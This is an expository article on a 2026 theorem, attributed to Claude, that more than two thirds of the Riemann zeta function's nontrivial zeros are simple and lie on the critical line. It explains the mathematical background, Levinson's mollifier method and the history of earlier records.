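# Claude's August 2026 theorem on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function: what it states, how the proof works, and what it means for the Riemann hypothesis

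## The zeta function, its zeros and the Riemann hypothesis

In August 2026 an unreleased research version of Claude, Anthropic's large language model, proved a theorem about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern the distribution of the prime numbers. Claude's *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) proves that at least 67.2% of the function's nontrivial zeros lie on one particular vertical line in the complex plane, up from the 41.6% proven previously.

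The zeta function starts out as an infinite sum. For any number s greater than 1,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

so that ζ(2), for instance, is π²/6, or about 1.645. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler found that the same function is also a product, with one factor for each prime:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 7⁻ˢ) × …

The two agree because multiplying out the product gives the term 1/nˢ exactly once for every whole number n. Each factor expands as a geometric series (the factor for 2 becomes 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/4ˢ + 1/8ˢ + …). The term 1/12ˢ, for example, arises only as 1/4ˢ from the factor for 2 times 1/3ˢ from the factor for 3, because 12 splits into primes in only one way. The equality links a sum over all whole numbers to a product over primes alone, which is why facts about ζ turn into facts about primes.

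Bernhard Riemann, in a short memoir of 1859, let s be a complex number, s = σ + it. The sum still converges when the real part σ is greater than 1. To the left of that it diverges, but the function itself continues. A simpler case shows how this can happen: the series 1 + x + x² + … has a finite value only for x between −1 and 1, where it equals 1/(1 − x), and that expression makes sense for every x except 1. In the same way there is exactly one smooth (in the technical term, analytic) extension of ζ to all complex numbers except s = 1, where the function becomes infinite. Part of the extension is easy to write down. For σ greater than 0,

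(1 − 2¹⁻ˢ) ζ(s) = 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − 1/4ˢ + …

and this gives, for example, ζ(1/2) ≈ −1.46. For the rest of the plane Riemann had his functional equation, an identity that expresses ζ(s) as ζ(1 − s) times a known factor.

### Zeros, and where they can be

A zero of the function is a number s with ζ(s) = 0. *Zeta zeros on the critical line* (Goldston and Suriajaya, 2025) gives the short argument that narrows down where the zeros lie. Euler's product has no zeros where σ is greater than 1, because it converges there and none of its factors is zero. The functional equation then implies that the only zeros with σ less than 0 are −2, −4, −6 and so on, where the known factor is zero. These are called the trivial zeros. In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin each proved that no zero has σ = 1 either. Every other zero therefore lies in the critical strip, where σ is strictly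 between 0 and 1.

There are infinitely many of these nontrivial zeros. A zero is usually written ρ = β + iγ, where β is its real part and γ its height. The three lowest above the real axis have real part 1/2 and heights of about 14.13, 21.02 and 25.01. The vertical line σ = 1/2, down the middle of the strip, is called the critical line. The Riemann hypothesis is the statement that every nontrivial zero lies on it.

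Riemann thought this very likely, but put the question aside because he did not need it for his immediate purpose. Goldston and Suriajaya cite a computation by Platt and Trudgian showing that all 12,363,153,437,138 zeros up to a height of about three trillion are on the line. Levent Alpöge gave a proof of the hypothesis on 20 November 2026. A day later, users and developers of the proof checker Lean certified it as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The August theorem predates that proof and does not use the hypothesis.

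Near a large number x, about one whole number in log x is prime (log is the natural logarithm throughout), and this density gives a smooth prediction for the number of primes up to x. The actual count fluctuates around that prediction, and Riemann found an exact formula in which each zero adds one wave to the fluctuation. As x grows, the wave from β + iγ oscillates in the variable log x with frequency γ, and its amplitude grows roughly like xᵝ. If every β is 1/2, no single wave outgrows √x, and the count of primes stays within a constant times √x · log x of the prediction. The converse also holds, so this bound is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A single zero with β = 0.7 would break the bound. At x = 10¹⁰⁰, its wave would have an amplitude on the scale of 10⁷⁰, compared with 10⁵⁰ for waves from the critical line.

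Zeros off the critical line come in pairs at the same height. Since ζ takes real values at real numbers, a zero at β + iγ comes with another at β − iγ, its reflection in the real axis. The functional equation implies that if ρ is a zero, so is 1 − ρ. Together, these symmetries take β + iγ to 1 − β + iγ, its mirror image in the critical line. A zero at 0.7 + 1000i would thus force one at 0.3 + 1000i (and two more at height −1000, which the counts below leave out). A zero on the line has β = 1/2, so it is its own mirror image and has no partner at that height.

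If the Riemann hypothesis is false, its counterexamples therefore come in off-line pairs. Goldston and Suriajaya call this elementary fact fundamental to their argument, and Claude's proof relies on it just as heavily, because an off-line pair always adds at least two to a count of zeros.

### Counting infinitely many zeros

The polynomial (x − 1)²(x − 3) has degree three but only two distinct roots, because the root 1 counts twice. Zeros of ζ can in principle repeat in the same way. A zero ρ has multiplicity m if ζ and its first m − 1 derivatives vanish at ρ but the m-th derivative does not, and it is called simple if m = 1. Nobody has found a multiple zero, and all twelve trillion zeros in the computation by Platt and Trudgian were simple. The Riemann hypothesis concerns only the position of the zeros, so multiple zeros on the critical line would not contradict it.

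Let N(T, 2T), or N for short, be the number of nontrivial zeros with height above T and at most 2T, each counted as often as its multiplicity. A formula that goes back to Riemann, and that Hans von Mangoldt proved in 1905, gives this number with great precision:

N(T, 2T) = (T/2π) · (log(T/2π) + 2 log 2 − 1) + O(log T)

The last term is an error of at most a constant times log T. For T = 1000, T/2π is 159.15 and its logarithm is 5.070, so the formula gives 159.15 × (5.070 + 1.386 − 1), or about 868 zeros with heights between 1000 and 2000. For very large T the first logarithm dominates and N is roughly (T/2π) · log T, but at T = 1000 this simpler approximation gives 1,099, which is much too high. The average gap between neighbouring heights near T is about 2π/log T, so the zeros slowly get closer together as T increases.

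This formula counts every zero in the strip but doesn't give their positions across it. It comes from an integral around the edge of a rectangle, whose value depends only on the number of zeros inside, counted with multiplicity. Showing that a given share of these zeros are on the line is much harder than finding the total.

Because there are infinitely many zeros, "a share" of them also needs a definition. For each T, take the ratio of the number of zeros on the line with heights between T and 2T to N(T, 2T). "At least two thirds of the zeros are on the line" means that for every ε greater than 0, there is a threshold T₀ such that the ratio is at least 2/3 − ε for every T beyond T₀. The computer-checked statement in Claude's paper has exactly this form. It does not give a value for T₀, so it implies nothing about any particular stretch of zeros, such as the 868 above. The choice of window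 matters little, because the heights from 0 to T break up into windows from T/2 to T, from T/4 to T/2 and so on, and a proportion that holds in all the high windows holds for the whole.

The notation o(N) stands for a quantity that becomes negligible compared with N, meaning that the quantity divided by N tends to zero. Likewise, o(1) stands for a quantity that itself tends to zero, so "at least (2/3 − o(1))N zeros" is a shorter way to write the statement with ε and T₀. A quantity that is o(N) can still grow without limit. For example, there are a thousand squares among the whole numbers up to a million, and a million among those up to a trillion. There are infinitely many squares, but their share of the whole numbers tends to zero.

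Zeros could in principle behave the same way. If about √N of the first N zeros were off the line, there would be a million exceptions among the first 10¹² zeros, or one in a million, and the proportion on the line would still tend to 100%. When the August result appeared, Howlett made the same point to general readers in *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*, explaining that a proof for "100 percent" of the zeros would still have left room for exceptions.

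### The explicit formula

The wave picture above is a special case of a more general identity, the explicit formula, and the proof uses the version that André Weil published in 1952. The formula weights the primes and their powers by the von Mangoldt function Λ(n). If n is a power of a prime p (p itself, p², p³ and so on), then Λ(n) = log p; for every other n it is zero. For example, Λ(7) = log 7 ≈ 1.946, Λ(8) = log 2 ≈ 0.693 and Λ(6) = 0. Primes become rarer as n grows, but the logarithm compensates, so Λ averages about 1. Its values from n = 1 to n = 100 add up to 94.0.

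Why should zeros and primes be linked by an identity at all? A polynomial offers a fair comparison. The polynomial P(x) = x² − 5x + 6 is also (x − 2)(x − 3), and its derivative divided by itself, P′/P, equals 1/(x − 2) + 1/(x − 3), with one term for each root. The same operation on ζ gives two different expansions. Applied to Euler's product it gives

−ζ′(s)/ζ(s) = Λ(1)/1ˢ + Λ(2)/2ˢ + Λ(3)/3ˢ + …

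which involves only prime powers. But ζ, like a polynomial, is also a product over its zeros (with some extra factors), and from that side ζ′/ζ has a term 1/(s − ρ) for each zero. Both expansions describe one function. Setting them equal, and averaging against a test function of one's choice, produces the explicit formula.

In words: a sum over the zeros equals a sum over the prime powers plus known smooth terms. In symbols, let F be a smooth even function that vanishes outside some finite interval, and let F̂(ξ) = ∫ F(u)e^(−iuξ) du be its Fourier transform, which measures how much of the frequency ξ the function F contains. For each zero put z = (ρ − 1/2)/i, which works out as γ − i(β − 1/2). Then

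Σ m F̂(z) = F̂(i/2) + F̂(−i/2) + ∫ F̂(τ) μ(τ) dτ − 2 Σ (Λ(n)/√n) F(log n)

where the sum on the left runs over all distinct nontrivial zeros, m being the multiplicity of each, and the sum on the right over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The left is the zero side and the right the prime side. The first two terms on the right come from the point s = 1, where ζ is infinite. The function μ(τ) is smooth and explicit, and for large τ very close to (1/2π) · log(τ/2π), the average number of zeros per unit of height near τ. So the integral is what the zero side would be if the zeros were spread out evenly, and the primes supply the correction.

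If F vanishes outside the interval from −log X to log X, the sum over primes stops at n = X. With X = 10 it has seven nonzero weights, at 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. One can then calculate the prime side from a finite list of primes, which gives the value of a sum over zeros without locating any of them. But shortening the interval spreads F̂ more widely, so with few primes the contributions of neighbouring zeros become hard to separate.

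On the zero side, the value of z also shows whether a zero lies on the critical line. For a zero on the line, β − 1/2 is 0 and z is the height γ, a real number. Off the line z is complex, and the two zeros in an off-line pair have complex conjugate values of z. It is easy to choose F so that F̂ is never negative at real numbers, and then each zero on the line contributes a positive amount or zero. This choice doesn't guarantee the same at complex numbers, just as x² is never negative for real x but i² = −1. The contribution of an off-line pair is real but may be negative.

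### What a symmetric matrix can tell

The remaining background is linear algebra, and a two-by-two example illustrates nearly all of it. A matrix is symmetric when its entry in row j and column k equals the one in row k and column j. The example is the symmetric matrix with rows (1, b) and (b, 1), where b is any real number.

An eigenvalue of a matrix is a number λ such that multiplying some nonzero vector by the matrix scales that vector by λ. Here the vector (1, 1) goes to (1 + b, 1 + b), so 1 + b is an eigenvalue. The vector (1, −1) goes to (1 − b, b − 1), so the other eigenvalue is 1 − b. A symmetric matrix with d rows has d real eigenvalues, counting repeats.

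The rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, and the positive index is the number of positive eigenvalues. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, which equals the sum of the diagonal entries, here 1 + 1 = 2. The squared norm is the sum of the squares of the eigenvalues, which equals the sum of the squares of all the entries, here 2 + 2b².

| b | Eigenvalues | Rank | Positive index | Trace | Squared norm |
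|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 3/2 and 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 and −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The same matrix defines the expression x² + 2bxy + y², which is never negative exactly when the matrix has no negative eigenvalue. With b = 2, for example, the expression equals 6 at x = y = 1 but −2 at x = 1, y = −1. The positive index is the largest dimension of a space of vectors on which the expression is positive everywhere except at the zero vector. Weil's form, from which the proof builds its matrix, is an expression of the same kind that takes functions instead of pairs of numbers.

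The trace and squared norm can be computed directly from a matrix's entries. The rank and positive index are counts that are harder to find, but the trace and squared norm put limits on them. For example, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the rank of a nonzero symmetric matrix is at least the square of its trace divided by its squared norm. For b = 1/2 this bound is 4/2.5 = 1.6, and since the rank is a whole number, it must be 2, which we can conclude without computing any eigenvalues. For b = 2 the rank is again 2, but the bound drops to 0.4 and is useless, because the negative eigenvalue lowers the trace while its square adds to the squared norm.

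## What the August 2026 paper proves

The revised version of Claude's paper, dated 11 August 2026, contains two theorems. Theorem A is about the zeta function, and Theorem B extends it to a family of related functions. Both are unconditional, meaning their proofs don't assume the Riemann hypothesis or any other unproved statement.

### Several ways to count zeros

A zero can fail to be a simple zero on the critical line because it lies off the line or because its multiplicity is greater than 1. The paper therefore uses several separate counts of the zeros with heights between T and 2T. The last column below gives each count for a made-up set of six simple zeros on the line, one double zero on the line, and one pair of simple zeros off the line.

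| Symbol | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | all zeros, with multiplicity | 10 |
| N_d | distinct zeros, each counted once | 9 |
| Nˢ | simple zeros, anywhere in the strip | 8 |
| N₀ | zeros on the line, with multiplicity | 8 |
| N₀ with a star | distinct zeros on the line | 7 |
| N₀ˢ | simple zeros on the line | 6 |

Every count in the table includes the simple zeros on the line, so N₀ˢ is at most as large as any of the others, and a lower bound for it is a lower bound for them all. N₀ˢ is at most the number of distinct zeros on the line, which is at most N₀, which is at most N (6, 7, 8 and 10 in the example). Similarly, N₀ˢ ≤ Nˢ ≤ N_d ≤ N (6, 8, 9 and 10).

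### Theorem A

As T tends to infinity,

(i) N₀ˢ(T, 2T) ≥ (2/3 − o(1)) · N(T, 2T)

(ii) N_d(T, 2T) ≥ (5/6 − o(1)) · N(T, 2T)

By part (i), at least two thirds of the zeros are both simple and on the critical line.

Part (ii) doesn't follow from part (i). Suppose that exactly two thirds of the zeros were simple and that the rest, counted with multiplicity, came in triples. The triples would contribute only N/9 distinct zeros, for a total of 7N/9, or about 78% of N. Part (ii) rules this out. If the rest came in doubles, the total would be 2N/3 + N/6 = 5N/6, which the theorem just allows.

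The proof leaves one thing free to choose, a "window". This is a fixed function that vanishes outside a finite interval, and its frequency-shifted copies serve as test functions in the explicit formula. The fractions 2/3 and 5/6 come from a flat window. A window in the shape of a cosine arch, named after Hugh Montgomery and his collaborator Taylor, improves the first constant to

3/2 − (1/√2) · cot(1/√2) = 0.67250…

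and the second to 0.83625…, which is halfway between the first and 1. No other window gives a larger constant in this argument.

### Old records and new bounds

The 67.2% that Anthropic announced is the constant 0.67250… written as a percentage and truncated to one decimal place (rounding it up would overstate the lower bound). The earlier 41.6% is 5/12, or 0.41666…, truncated in the same way. The flat window alone raises the bound from 5/12 to 8/12.

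The older figure comes from Pratt, Robles and colleagues (2018), in *More than five-twelfths of the zeros of ζ*, who used a mollifier, a finite sum that damps the large values of the zeta function. They counted all zeros on the line with multiplicity, not only the simple ones. Claude's revised paper mistakenly gives 5/12 as the old record for zeros that are both simple and on the line. The revision introduced this error; the first version had compared 5/12 with zeros on the line. Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, gives the two old records separately, as 0.417293 for zeros on the line and 0.407511 for those that are also simple. The advance for simple zeros on the line is therefore slightly larger than the comparison in Claude's paper suggests.

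The improvement is smaller for distinct zeros. Claude's paper cites Wu's 2015 result of 66.03% as the record, but Lamzouri credits Ki and Lee with proving that more than 70% of the zeros are distinct.

| Share of the zeros | Unconditional record before August 2026 | New bound | Formerly known only under the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the line | 0.4173 | 0.6725 | 1, by assumption |
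| Simple and on the line | 0.4075 | 0.6725 | 0.6725 by the same kind of argument; 0.7037 at best |
| Distinct | 0.70 | 0.8362 | 0.8333 by the same kind of argument; 0.8477 at best |

Earlier authors had already obtained these constants by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Montgomery showed in 1973 that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple, and he and Taylor then raised this to 0.6725. Conrey, Ghosh and Gonek proved that at least 5/6 are distinct. Claude's proof reaches these numbers without the hypothesis, and it also shows that these simple zeros lie on the critical line, which the earlier authors had assumed. Other methods had already given stronger bounds under the hypothesis. Bui and Heath-Brown proved that at least 19/27 of the zeros, or 70.37%, are simple, and Chirre, Gonçalves and de Laat proved that at least 84.77% are distinct.

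### Dirichlet L-functions

The zeta function is the simplest member of a large family. To get another member, replace the numerators in 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … by a repeating pattern of coefficients. The pattern 1, 0, −1, 0, for example, gives

L(s, χ) = 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

whose value at s = 1 is π/4. The pattern must be a Dirichlet character modulo q. This is a function χ on the whole numbers that repeats with period q, satisfies χ(mn) = χ(m)χ(n), and is zero exactly at the numbers that share a factor with q. Its values can be complex. The sum of χ(n)/nˢ over all n, extended to the complex plane as for ζ, is a Dirichlet L-function. Where the zeros of ζ govern how many primes there are, the zeros of L-functions govern how the primes divide among remainders. The example above, with q = 4, concerns primes that leave remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4.

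A character is primitive if it doesn't come from a character with a smaller modulus. If we also set χ to zero at multiples of 3 in the example, we get a character modulo 12 that is not primitive. Its L-function is the old one multiplied by 1 + 1/3ˢ. The extra factor has infinitely many zeros, all with real part 0 and unrelated to the primes. Restricting the theorem to primitive characters excludes such zeros.

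Theorem B extends Theorem A unchanged to L(s, χ) for any fixed primitive character χ, with the same constants, including 0.6725 and 0.8362 for the better window. When χ takes complex values, the zeros of L(s, χ) need not be symmetric about the real axis, but they are still symmetric about the critical line, and the proof needs only this symmetry. Because χ is fixed before T grows, the height at which the bound takes effect may depend on the modulus q of χ. For a single L-function of this kind, the first version of the paper cites Wu's 2019 records of about 41.7% of zeros on the line and 40.7% simple.

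The proportion can also be averaged over many characters, and this average had been easier to bound. *Zeros of Dirichlet L-functions on the critical line* (2021) reached 61.07% on the line and 60.44% simple and on the line, averaging over primitive characters and their moduli. A third version of Claude's paper, dated 21 August, gives averages of at least 81.1% simple and on the line and 90.5% distinct, using weights that fall smoothly to zero at the largest modulus. These averages have weaker support than Theorems A and B because the paper omits the details of the argument and mentions only independent derivations as a check, and the computer-checked proof doesn't cover these averages.

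### The derivative of the completed zeta function

The same argument gives a result about another function, the derivative of

ξ(s) = ½ · s(s − 1) · π^(−s/2) · Γ(s/2) · ζ(s)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to complex numbers. The extra factors cancel the trivial zeros of ζ and its infinite value at s = 1. What remains is the completed zeta function, which is finite everywhere, satisfies ξ(s) = ξ(1 − s), and has exactly the nontrivial zeros of ζ as its zeros. On the critical line ξ takes real values. Between two neighbouring zeros on the line its graph must therefore turn around, and at the turning point the derivative ξ′ has a zero. The Riemann hypothesis implies that all the zeros of ξ′ are on the line as well.

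Claude's paper proves that at least 85.8% of the zeros of ξ′ are simple and on the critical line, and that at least 92.9% are distinct. A window given by a polynomial of degree four raises these figures to 86.9% and 93.4%. Brian Conrey proved in 1989 that at least 79.9% are simple and on the line. Assuming the Riemann hypothesis, Farmer, Gonek and Lee had already obtained the same 85.8% bound for simple zeros, and Chirre, Gonçalves and de Laat had obtained 88.25%.

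The new bound of 86.864% is an improvement only for simple zeros. Wu had already shown unconditionally in 2015 that at least 86.957% of the zeros of ξ′ are on the line if multiple zeros are counted too.

### The remaining third, and the missing height

Theorem A gives a lower bound, so the true share may be anything from that bound up to 100%. The proof doesn't cover the remaining third of the zeros, and it doesn't show that any zero lies off the line or is multiple.

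A calculation in the first version shows how far such a bound can fall short. All 868 zeros with heights between 1000 and 2000 are known to be simple and on the line. Applied to these heights with flat-topped windows, the inequality behind part (i) guarantees only about half of them (49% or 51%, depending on how gradually the window falls to zero at its ends). Part of the shortfall comes from allowing for zeros just outside the range, which lowers the guaranteed share by about 12 percentage points at this height and by a negligible amount at great heights.

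The theorem doesn't specify a height above which the bound holds, but the paper shows that, for large T, the guaranteed proportion falls short of its limit by at most a constant times log log T / log T. This ratio decreases very slowly, from 0.12 at T = 10¹² to 0.024 at T = 10¹⁰⁰. The paper doesn't calculate the constant, though someone could in principle work it out from the proof.

Lamzouri has since narrowed down what the zeros not covered by Claude's theorem can be like. His proof gives the same constants as Claude's, plus two bounds that aren't in Claude's paper. The first is that at least 88.76% of the zeros are simple or on the line, so at most 11.24% can be both multiple and off the line. The second is that the share of zeros that are simple and the share that are on the line average at least 83.62%. At least one of the two shares must therefore be that high, although the proof doesn't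 determine which. If only 67.25% of the zeros were simple, for instance, practically all zeros would have to be on the line.

### Changes between the versions

The first version, dated 10 August, had a slightly different title, which said that the zeros "lie on the critical line" but did not mention simplicity. It contained five theorems. Three dealt separately with distinct zeros on the line, simple zeros on the line, and distinct zeros anywhere. A fourth gave the better window, and a fifth covered the L-functions. The revision merges the first four into Theorem A, and the fifth becomes Theorem B. The constants for these results did not change.

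The revision is also shorter, at 17 pages instead of more than 30. It drops the numerical experiments, the symbolic checks of the constants and an appendix on how Claude found the proof. Anthropic, which posted the revision on 13 August, says it was meant to make the proof clearer and add historical context. The revision also gives Aryan more credit, naming him in the acknowledgments as the first to prove the unconditional identity that the prime-number part of the argument depends on.

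The 21 August version lists as its authors Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, the two Anthropic mathematicians who checked the proof, and includes a note that Claude discovered and wrote the argument. It leaves Theorems A and B unchanged, keeps the 5/12 result for simple zeros on the critical line, and adds the averages over L-functions and an appendix on the discovery.

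## How earlier records were set

Before 2026, mathematicians had two methods for proving that a positive share of the zeros lies on the critical line. In the older one, they looked for places where a real-valued version of the zeta function changes sign. Norman Levinson introduced the other in 1974. It gives an upper bound on the number of zeros off the line, and it produced every record from one third to five twelfths.

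### Changes of sign

On the critical line ζ(1/2 + it) is usually a complex number, so it has no sign. But the functional equation h(s)ζ(s) = h(1 − s)ζ(1 − s), where h(s) = π^(−s/2) Γ(s/2), makes h(s)ζ(s) real at every point of the line. Dividing by the positive number |h(1/2 + it)| gives a real function Z(t) with the same absolute value as ζ(1/2 + it). Wherever Z changes sign, ζ has a zero on the line. For example, Z(0) = ζ(1/2) ≈ −1.46, and Z becomes positive at t = 14.13, negative at 21.02 and positive again at 25.01, which are the heights of the three lowest zeros.

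G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros are on the line, a result that *Levinson's theorem and its generalization for Dirichlet L-functions* (2025) traces to these sign changes. A standard version of the argument compares the integrals of Z and |Z| from T to 2T. If Z kept the same sign over that range, the two integrals would be equal apart from sign. But the integral of |Z| is at least a constant times T, while the integral of Z is much smaller because Z's positive and negative stretches nearly cancel. So Z changes sign somewhere between T and 2T for every large T.

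In 1921 Hardy and J. E. Littlewood improved this by proving that the number of zeros on the line up to height T is at least a constant times T. The total number of zeros up to that height is roughly (T/2π) · log T, so the share this bound gives still tends to zero as T grows. Carl Ludwig Siegel obtained a constant of about 0.027 in 1932. At T = 10¹², 0.027T is about 0.7% of the zeros, and at T = 10¹⁰⁰ it is about 0.07%.

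To prove that a positive proportion of the zeros is on the line, one must find sign changes of Z on a much finer scale, comparable to the average gap of 2π/log T between zeros. On that scale Z is too uneven for the comparison of integrals to work. Its average square grows like log T, mainly because of rare but very large values. In 1942 Atle Selberg multiplied Z by a function that is never negative and tends to be small where |Z| is large. This factor creates no new sign changes, and the product is much more even than Z. Selberg could then prove that the proportion is positive, although the value he obtained was very small.

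Counting sign changes never gives a negative lower bound, which would be worthless. But Pratt and colleagues point out that it doesn't give large proportions, partly because the gaps between zeros are so irregular.

### Levinson's method

The second method starts from the fact that zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, so the number of zeros on the line is the total minus twice the number to its left. If at most a third of the zeros are on the left, then at most a third are on the right, and at least a third are on the line.

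Gonek, in *Three Lectures on the Riemann Zeta-Function*, explains how to bound the number on the left through the derivative ζ′. Andreas Speiser had proved in 1934 that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when ζ′ has no zeros in the left half of the critical strip. Levinson and Hugh Montgomery then showed that, up to height T, ζ and ζ′ have the same number of zeros to the left of the line, with a difference of at most a constant times log T. According to the American Institute of Mathematics' *Speiser's criterion*, this result led Levinson to his method. By the functional equation, the zeros of ζ′ on the left correspond to zeros on the right of the function

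G(s) = ζ(s) + ζ′(s)/L, where L = log(T/2π).

Levinson (1974) reached G more directly in *More Than One Third of Zeros of Riemann's Zeta-Function*. On the critical line, ζ is zero wherever h·G is purely imaginary. As t increases, h rotates around the origin, and each half-turn of h·G crosses the imaginary axis and gives a zero of ζ. On its own, h would make about N half-turns, which is the full number of zeros. But each zero of G to the right of the line cancels two half-turns. If N_G is the number of these zeros, then at least N − 2N_G zeros of ζ are on the line, apart from a negligible error.

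To bound N_G, Levinson used a lemma of Littlewood's. Take a tall rectangle from height T to 2T and add up the distances from its left edge to all the zeros of G inside. Up to negligible terms, the sum is 1/2π times the integral of log|G| along the left edge. Levinson placed this edge just to the left of the critical line, at real part a = 1/2 − R/L for a fixed number R. Every zero counted in N_G is then at least R/L away from the edge, so

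N_G · R/L ≤ (T/2π) · (average of log|G(a + it)|).

Since N is about TL/2π, the share N_G/N is at most this average divided by R.

Littlewood's lemma, applied to a rectangle whose left edge is a fixed distance to the right of the critical line, shows that the zeros cluster around the line. Harald Bohr and Edmund Landau proved in 1914 that for any fixed σ greater than 1/2, the share of zeros with real part above σ tends to zero. Their result doesn't show that any zeros lie exactly on the line.

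The average of a logarithm is difficult to calculate, but it is never larger than the logarithm of the average. Applying this to |G|² gives

share of zeros on the line ≥ 1 − (1/R) · log(average of |G(a + it)|²),

and the average of a square is something that number theorists know how to calculate.

### What the mollifier does

The last step weakens the bound only slightly if |G|² is nearly constant, but greatly if it fluctuates. Suppose a quantity equals 0.01 half the time and 100 the other half. The average of its logarithm is 0, but the logarithm of its average is log 50.005, or about 3.9. G fluctuates this much near the critical line. The average of |G|² grows with log T, so for any fixed R the bound becomes negative once T is large enough.

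Levinson therefore multiplied G by a mollifier M, a finite sum that approximates 1/ζ. Multiplying out the reciprocal of Euler's product gives

1/ζ(s) = 1 − 1/2ˢ − 1/3ˢ − 1/5ˢ + 1/6ˢ − 1/7ˢ + 1/10ˢ − …

The mollifier stops this series at some number y and lets the coefficients shrink gradually to zero. For y = 10, apart from a slight further adjustment, it is

M(s) = 1 − 0.70/2ˢ − 0.52/3ˢ − 0.30/5ˢ + 0.22/6ˢ − 0.15/7ˢ.

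Where ζ is large, M tends to be small, so the product GM varies less than G. Every zero of G is also a zero of GM, so an upper bound on the number of zeros of GM also holds for G.

With R = 1.3, Levinson found that the average of |GM|² was below 2.3502. The bound is then 1 − log(2.3502)/1.3, or 34.3%, slightly more than a third. An average of 3.67 or more would have given no useful bound, since log 3.67 is 1.3. The number theorist Henryk Iwaniec called the method a gamble because it isn't clear in advance that the average will be small enough.

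### Why longer mollifiers help, and why they are hard to use

The main parameter is the mollifier's length, y = T^θ. A larger exponent θ means more terms and a better approximation to 1/ζ. Young (2010), in *A short proof of Levinson's theorem*, gives a general formula for the limit of the average of |GM|² as T grows. For Levinson's choices, including R = 1.3, it works out as roughly

0.5 + 0.738/θ + 0.749θ.

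| Exponent θ | Average of \|GM\|² | Share on the line, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3.64 | 0.7% |
| 1/2 | 2.35 | 34.3% |
| 4/7 | 2.22 | 38.7% |

Below about θ = 0.247, these choices give no positive bound. Conrey, Farmer and colleagues (2025) showed in *Short mollifiers of the Riemann zeta-function* that replacing G with a better combination of ζ and its derivatives gives a positive share for every θ above zero, and a share of more than 2θ/3 when θ is small. Specialists had long believed that Levinson's method always failed for short mollifiers.

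David Farmer conjectured in 1993 that the formula for the average remains true for arbitrarily long mollifiers, and showed that this would put 100% of the zeros on the line. Sandro Bettin and Steven Gonek later proved that the conjecture would also imply the full Riemann hypothesis.

Proving the formula for long mollifiers is the difficult part. Squaring a finite sum produces a product for every pair of terms. The products of each term with itself give the main part of the average, while the others oscillate and largely cancel. As Gonek explains in his lectures, this cancellation is easy to prove for sums of fewer than about T terms. Near the critical line, ζ behaves roughly like a sum of √T terms, so its product with the mollifier has about T^(1/2 + θ) terms, which is fewer than T only if θ is less than 1/2.

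Going beyond 1/2 requires estimating what the unequal pairs contribute. This leads to Kloosterman sums, which add up complex numbers of absolute value 1 whose angles depend on both a whole number and its inverse modulo q. In 1985 Balasubramanian, Conrey and Heath-Brown used bounds for these sums to reach θ = 9/17, or about 0.529. Conrey reached 4/7, or about 0.571, with stronger estimates by Deshouillers and Iwaniec.

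Even with θ below 1/2, the calculation took Levinson more than 30 pages, and at one point 24 terms had to cancel. Young's version of the whole proof takes only eight pages, but Pratt and colleagues note that improved mollifiers still require very long calculations.

### From one third to five twelfths

Conrey (1989), in *At least two fifths of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, combined the longer mollifier with two changes that didn't depend on its length. He allowed higher derivatives of ζ in G, and he adjusted how the mollifier's coefficients shrink to zero. An earlier version of these changes had given him 36.6% with θ just under 1/2. With θ just under 4/7, the bound rose to 40.88%.

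Bui, Conrey and Young (2010), in *More than 41% of the zeros of the zeta function*, combined Conrey's mollifier with a second one of a different shape. This raised the bound by only 0.17 percentage points, to 41.05%.

Shaoji Feng's figure changed several times because it depended on the length of his own second mollifier. Feng first assumed a length exponent of 4/7, which Bui and colleagues could not verify. He then reduced it to 1/2, which gave a bound of 41.28%, but other mathematicians found a gap in that argument too. Without further work, only 3/7 was justified, and the bound fell to 41.07%. Kyle Pratt and Nicolas Robles later proved that exponents up to 6/11 work, which confirmed the 41.28%.

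Pratt and colleagues then designed a mollifier for the whole combination of ζ and its derivatives, whereas earlier mollifiers had mainly approximated 1/ζ alone. Their 2020 paper raised the bound to 41.73%, just above five twelfths.

| Year | Author | On the line | Simple and on the line | Exponents θ (upper limits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Levinson | 34.3% | 34.3% | 1/2 |
| 1989 | Conrey | 40.88% | 40.13% | 4/7 |
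| 2010 | Bui and colleagues | 41.05% | 40.58% | 4/7 and 1/2 |
| 2012 | Feng | 41.07%, later 41.28% | – | 4/7 and 3/7, later 1/2 |
| 2020 | Pratt and colleagues | 41.73% | 40.75% | 4/7 |

In the three decades after Conrey's result, the bound for zeros on the line thus rose by less than one percentage point.

The bounds for simple zeros are lower because they don't benefit from the higher derivatives. Roger Heath-Brown observed in 1979, as Selberg did independently, that all the zeros guaranteed by Levinson's method are simple. At a multiple zero of ζ, both ζ and ζ′ are zero, so Levinson's G is too. Multiple zeros on the line therefore count towards the upper bound for the zeros of G, and the method subtracts them along with the zeros off the line. This argument doesn't work when G contains higher derivatives, because G then need not be zero at a double zero of ζ.

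### Distinct zeros

The records for distinct zeros came indirectly from the same methods. In 1995 Farmer combined bounds for simple zeros of the derivatives of ξ, the completed zeta function, to prove that at least 63.95% of the zeros are distinct. Xiaosheng Wu raised this to 66.03% in 2015, still below Ki and Lee's 70%.

The derivatives help because each differentiation lowers the multiplicity of a zero by one. For instance, a triple zero of ξ is a double zero of ξ′. Conrey's bound for ξ′ implies that at most 20.13% of its zeros are multiple, which limits how many zeros of ξ can have multiplicity three or more.

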